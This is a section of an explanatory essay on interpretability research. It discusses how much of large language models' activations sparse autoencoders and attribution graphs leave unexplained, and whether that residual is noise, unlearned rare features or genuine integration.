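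## What the decompositions leave unexplained

None of these decompositions reproduces a large model completely, and researchers call the remainder *dark matter*. A holist may suspect that this remainder is the integration itself, which methods that look for separate parts would tend to miss. This is hard to check from the published figures, because they are shares of different quantities.

### Shares of different wholes

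The simplest figure is the share of variance in one layer's activations that remains after subtracting an SAE's reconstruction. According to Shi and colleagues, who collected the published figures, Anthropic reported in 2024 that three SAEs of different sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving at most 35% unexplained.

Another figure, the *replacement score*, comes from attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders reproduce a model's layers only approximately, and their graphs represent the difference as *error nodes*. These nodes feed into later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

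In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that they found attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This share is their own judgement, and they say it is difficult to quantify. They add that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

| Measure | Share of what | Example | Unexplained |
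|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | The variance of activations at one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Up to 35% |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output, traced to its origin | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Satisfying graphs | Prompts the researchers tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

These figures do not show that the decompositions leave more of Haiku unexplained than of Sonnet, or that graphs are worse than SAEs, because even one transcoder on one model yields very different figures on different measures. The transcoder behind the 39% figure had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and error nodes supplied about 20% of the input to the important nodes in its graphs.

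The 39% is larger than the 20% because losses build up along a path. The average path in these graphs had 2.3 steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%, close to the measured replacement score of 0.61. An older kind of transcoder, which covers a single layer, kept almost as much at each step (78%), but its paths averaged 3.7 steps. By the same rough calculation it should score 0.40, and it scored 0.37. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from path length.

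A graph can also fail to explain an answer for reasons unrelated to error nodes. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. For a disguised request to write malware, by contrast, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

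The additivity residual that Ma and colleagues measured is different again. It is a share of the variance in a behaviour, and their experiment left the SAE's own error in place. An SAE that fails to explain a third of the variance in activations could therefore have an additivity residual of 2%, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

### How one direction hides a poor reconstruction

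Shares of variance can also mislead when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lay along a single direction. The cause is *massive activations*, huge values that early layers write into a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values draw attention to those tokens and can be nearly the same regardless of the text.

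In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance. But suppose we divide the variance into 890 equal units. About 889 of them lie along the dominant direction, and all the other directions share the remaining one, which Delisle and Tan call the content variance. The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly and missed 0.33 of the last unit. As a share of the whole, the loss is 0.33 ÷ 890, or 0.04%. As a share of the content, it is 33.0%. In general, if the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance,

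unexplained share = *w* × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

When *w* is close to 1, the second term almost vanishes, however bad the reconstruction of the content.

The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. Suppose it points along the first of two coordinates, and an SAE has to reconstruct the point (10, 0). It could use one feature along (1, 0) with strength 10, or two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, whose sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which is far from anything the model normally produces, so the feature seems very important. Delisle and Tan separated the effect of losing the sideways part from that of losing the part along the dominant direction in four models, and losing the sideways part alone accounted for 88–100%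 of the average damage.

Training does not favour one set of features over another. Of the 50 most important features in one SAE for GPT-2, an average of 47 had no match in another SAE trained from a different random start. When an SAE divides a single direction into two features, the features depend on each other because of that division. A researcher might mistake them for parts of the network that depend on each other, which would look like evidence for holism.

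Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the most important features then recurred in other runs, up from 4–39.5%. The unexplained share of the content variance fell by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models tested. The ordinary SAEs missed 12–33% of the content variance, so a good deal remains unexplained even after the correction. Many published SAEs avoid the problem because their makers rescaled the activations first. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the overall and content figures typically differ by 5% or less.

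### Features that just miss the cutoff

Many SAEs are TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. For example, the public TopK SAEs that the open-research group EleutherAI trained on Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies what happens to features close to the cutoff.

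Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's strength drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. An attribution graph that keeps the original selection would predict only that the second feature's strength falls from 3.0 to 2.8.

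Such swaps are common. On five pairs of public SAEs at neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again. This cut the typical error in the features' strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

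Yet the margin graph, though more accurate, was worse at predicting what the model would do. Li put each graph's predicted strengths back into the model and measured its preference for the correct form of a verb. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard one and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. The test had kept the residual as it was before the intervention, but in the real model the residual changes too. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the reconstruction jumps while the activations barely change, so the residual has to jump the opposite way. At the median, the features that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activations changed.

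The line between explained and unexplained therefore depends partly on the SAE's selection rule, and can shift even when the network barely changes. With an SAE that keeps every positive score, the features that crossed zero accounted for only about 5% of the change in strengths. Li also compared graphs from SAEs trained from different random starts. One SAE's features, suitably combined, could reproduce 85% of another's graph, but only 47% when each SAE used just its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered about three-quarters of the difference. These experiments used very small models, and Li ran the test of verb forms on only one pair of SAEs.

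### Why size says little about content

A small part of a model's activations can affect what it says more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study, led by Wes Gurnee, that computed a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. Each direction makes the model more likely to produce its word, now or later. The best 16 of these directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. When the researchers swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. Nobody has independently replicated the study, which used a company's private models. The test also measured only what the model would say, so the rest of the representation may matter for other things.

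Conversely, in another study that Shi and colleagues cite, an SAE devoted 593 features to the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had no effect on the model's output except at the first token. An unexplained 5% could therefore matter more than an unexplained 35%. Researchers have to examine the structure and effects of dark matter to find out whether it is noise, features that the SAE has not learned, or the integration itself.

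### The case for noise

If part of the activations were random variation, no list of features could describe it compactly, and SAEs would stop improving at some size. Their error does appear to approach a floor. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × *N*^(−0.317),

where *N* is the number of directions in the SAE. This gives 31% for 16,384 directions and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%.

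OpenAI researchers who had found the same pattern in 2024 tested the noise explanation by training SAEs on random numbers. Doubling the SAE's size cut the part of the error that shrinks with size by about 16% for GPT-2's activations, but by less than 3% for the random numbers. A random component in the activations would therefore look like a floor on the error as SAEs grow. But the floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has trained, so it does not prove that any error is irreducible. SAEs would also do badly on real structure active at almost every token, because they can use only a few features at a time.

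Models use some of the leftover part, whatever it is. Shi and colleagues report that removing error nodes from one layer-to-layer account of a model severely disrupted its behaviour. Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, and he called the errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes how two later studies made the comparison fairer by using the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. The extra harm then disappeared, so SAE errors are apparently no more harmful than ordinary differences between activations.

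If the remainder turned out to be noise that the model does not use, it would not support the holist's case, because an explanation can omit such noise without losing anything that needed explaining.

### Features too rare to learn

SAEs learn common features first, so a large number of rare ones could make up much of the residual. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with known true directions, some much more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common.

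Engels and colleagues looked for signs of missing features in the errors of real SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They predicted each SAE's error from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The best fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This alone does not rule out noise, because an activation is the reconstruction plus the error, so a weighted sum could also pick out random variation in directions that the SAE had ignored.

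The length of the error is better evidence. Suppose an SAE has missed two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 3 when active. Multiplying the activation along the first direction by 2 and along the second by 3, then adding, gives 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are active, and this is exactly the squared length of the error. A weighted sum can't predict the squared length of noise that is equally likely to point either way, unless the noise's size depends on the rest of the activation. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, weighted sums of the activation's components accounted for 70–95% of the variance in the squared length, which suggests that unlearned features make up a good part of the error.

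They call the part of the error that a weighted sum can predict *linear error*, and the rest *nonlinear error*. The linear error shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if it consists partly of features that only a larger SAE would learn. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are modest, so the two parts may well contain some of the same things.

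This explanation would support Lillicrap and Kording's doubts more than the holist's. A network with millions of rare features can still be a set of parts, but there may be too many of them for anyone to understand.

### Whether the remainder is the integration itself

The best evidence for the holist is that, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error hardly changed as the SAEs grew, at least in the middle layers where Engels and colleagues could compare most sizes. They warn that if some of this error consists of nonlinear combinations of features, SAEs may never learn that part. They also found that the SAE's output could predict half of the nonlinear error at one layer, as one would expect if the error depended on the features the SAE had found.

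They say this last result may be misleading, because the error is by definition the activation minus the SAE's output, so the two are bound to be related. The SAE can also create nonlinear error in a network that only adds. Suppose a network adds 2 along one direction when *a* is on and 1 along another when *b* is on, and an SAE can keep only one feature at a time. It reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it keeps the stronger and drops the other, leaving a residual of 1. By the usual formula, the interaction in the residual is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although the network has no interaction.

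Engels and colleagues tested how much of the nonlinear error could come from the SAE by building artificial activations out of known features and adding noise, either to the activations or to the SAE's reconstruction. The measured nonlinear error correlated strongly with the noise in the reconstruction (0.90) but only weakly with the noise in the activations (0.14). This supports the view that much of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE. When they used a better method of choosing features for the real activations, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5% but the nonlinear part barely changed, so a poor choice of features is not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

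The nonlinear error also does not seem especially important to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear part contained the integration and the linear part only rare details, one might expect the nonlinear part to matter more for its size.

Attempts to explain more of the activations by combining features, such as those by Koromilas and colleagues and by Claflin, have had little success so far, but they do not rule out more complicated combinations.

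Another, more basic reason not to expect integration in the residual is that an SAE describes the activations at one place, whereas integration happens between one place and the next. In the XOR network, one SAE could rebuild the two inputs exactly and another could rebuild the two hidden units exactly, leaving no residual, even though the output depends entirely on the inputs taken together. The circle of weekdays likewise showed that an explanation can lose structure without leaving a residual. Conversely, an SAE with too few directions leaves a large residual even when the network only adds. The size of the residual therefore doesn't show whether a network integrates its inputs in a way that analysis misses.

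A fairer test of the holist's suspicion would turn two features on separately and together, calculate the interaction in the residual, and repeat this with artificial activations that are sums of the same features. Only interaction that does not also appear with the artificial activations could be attributed to the network. The holist would still have to show that no short rule describes that interaction.
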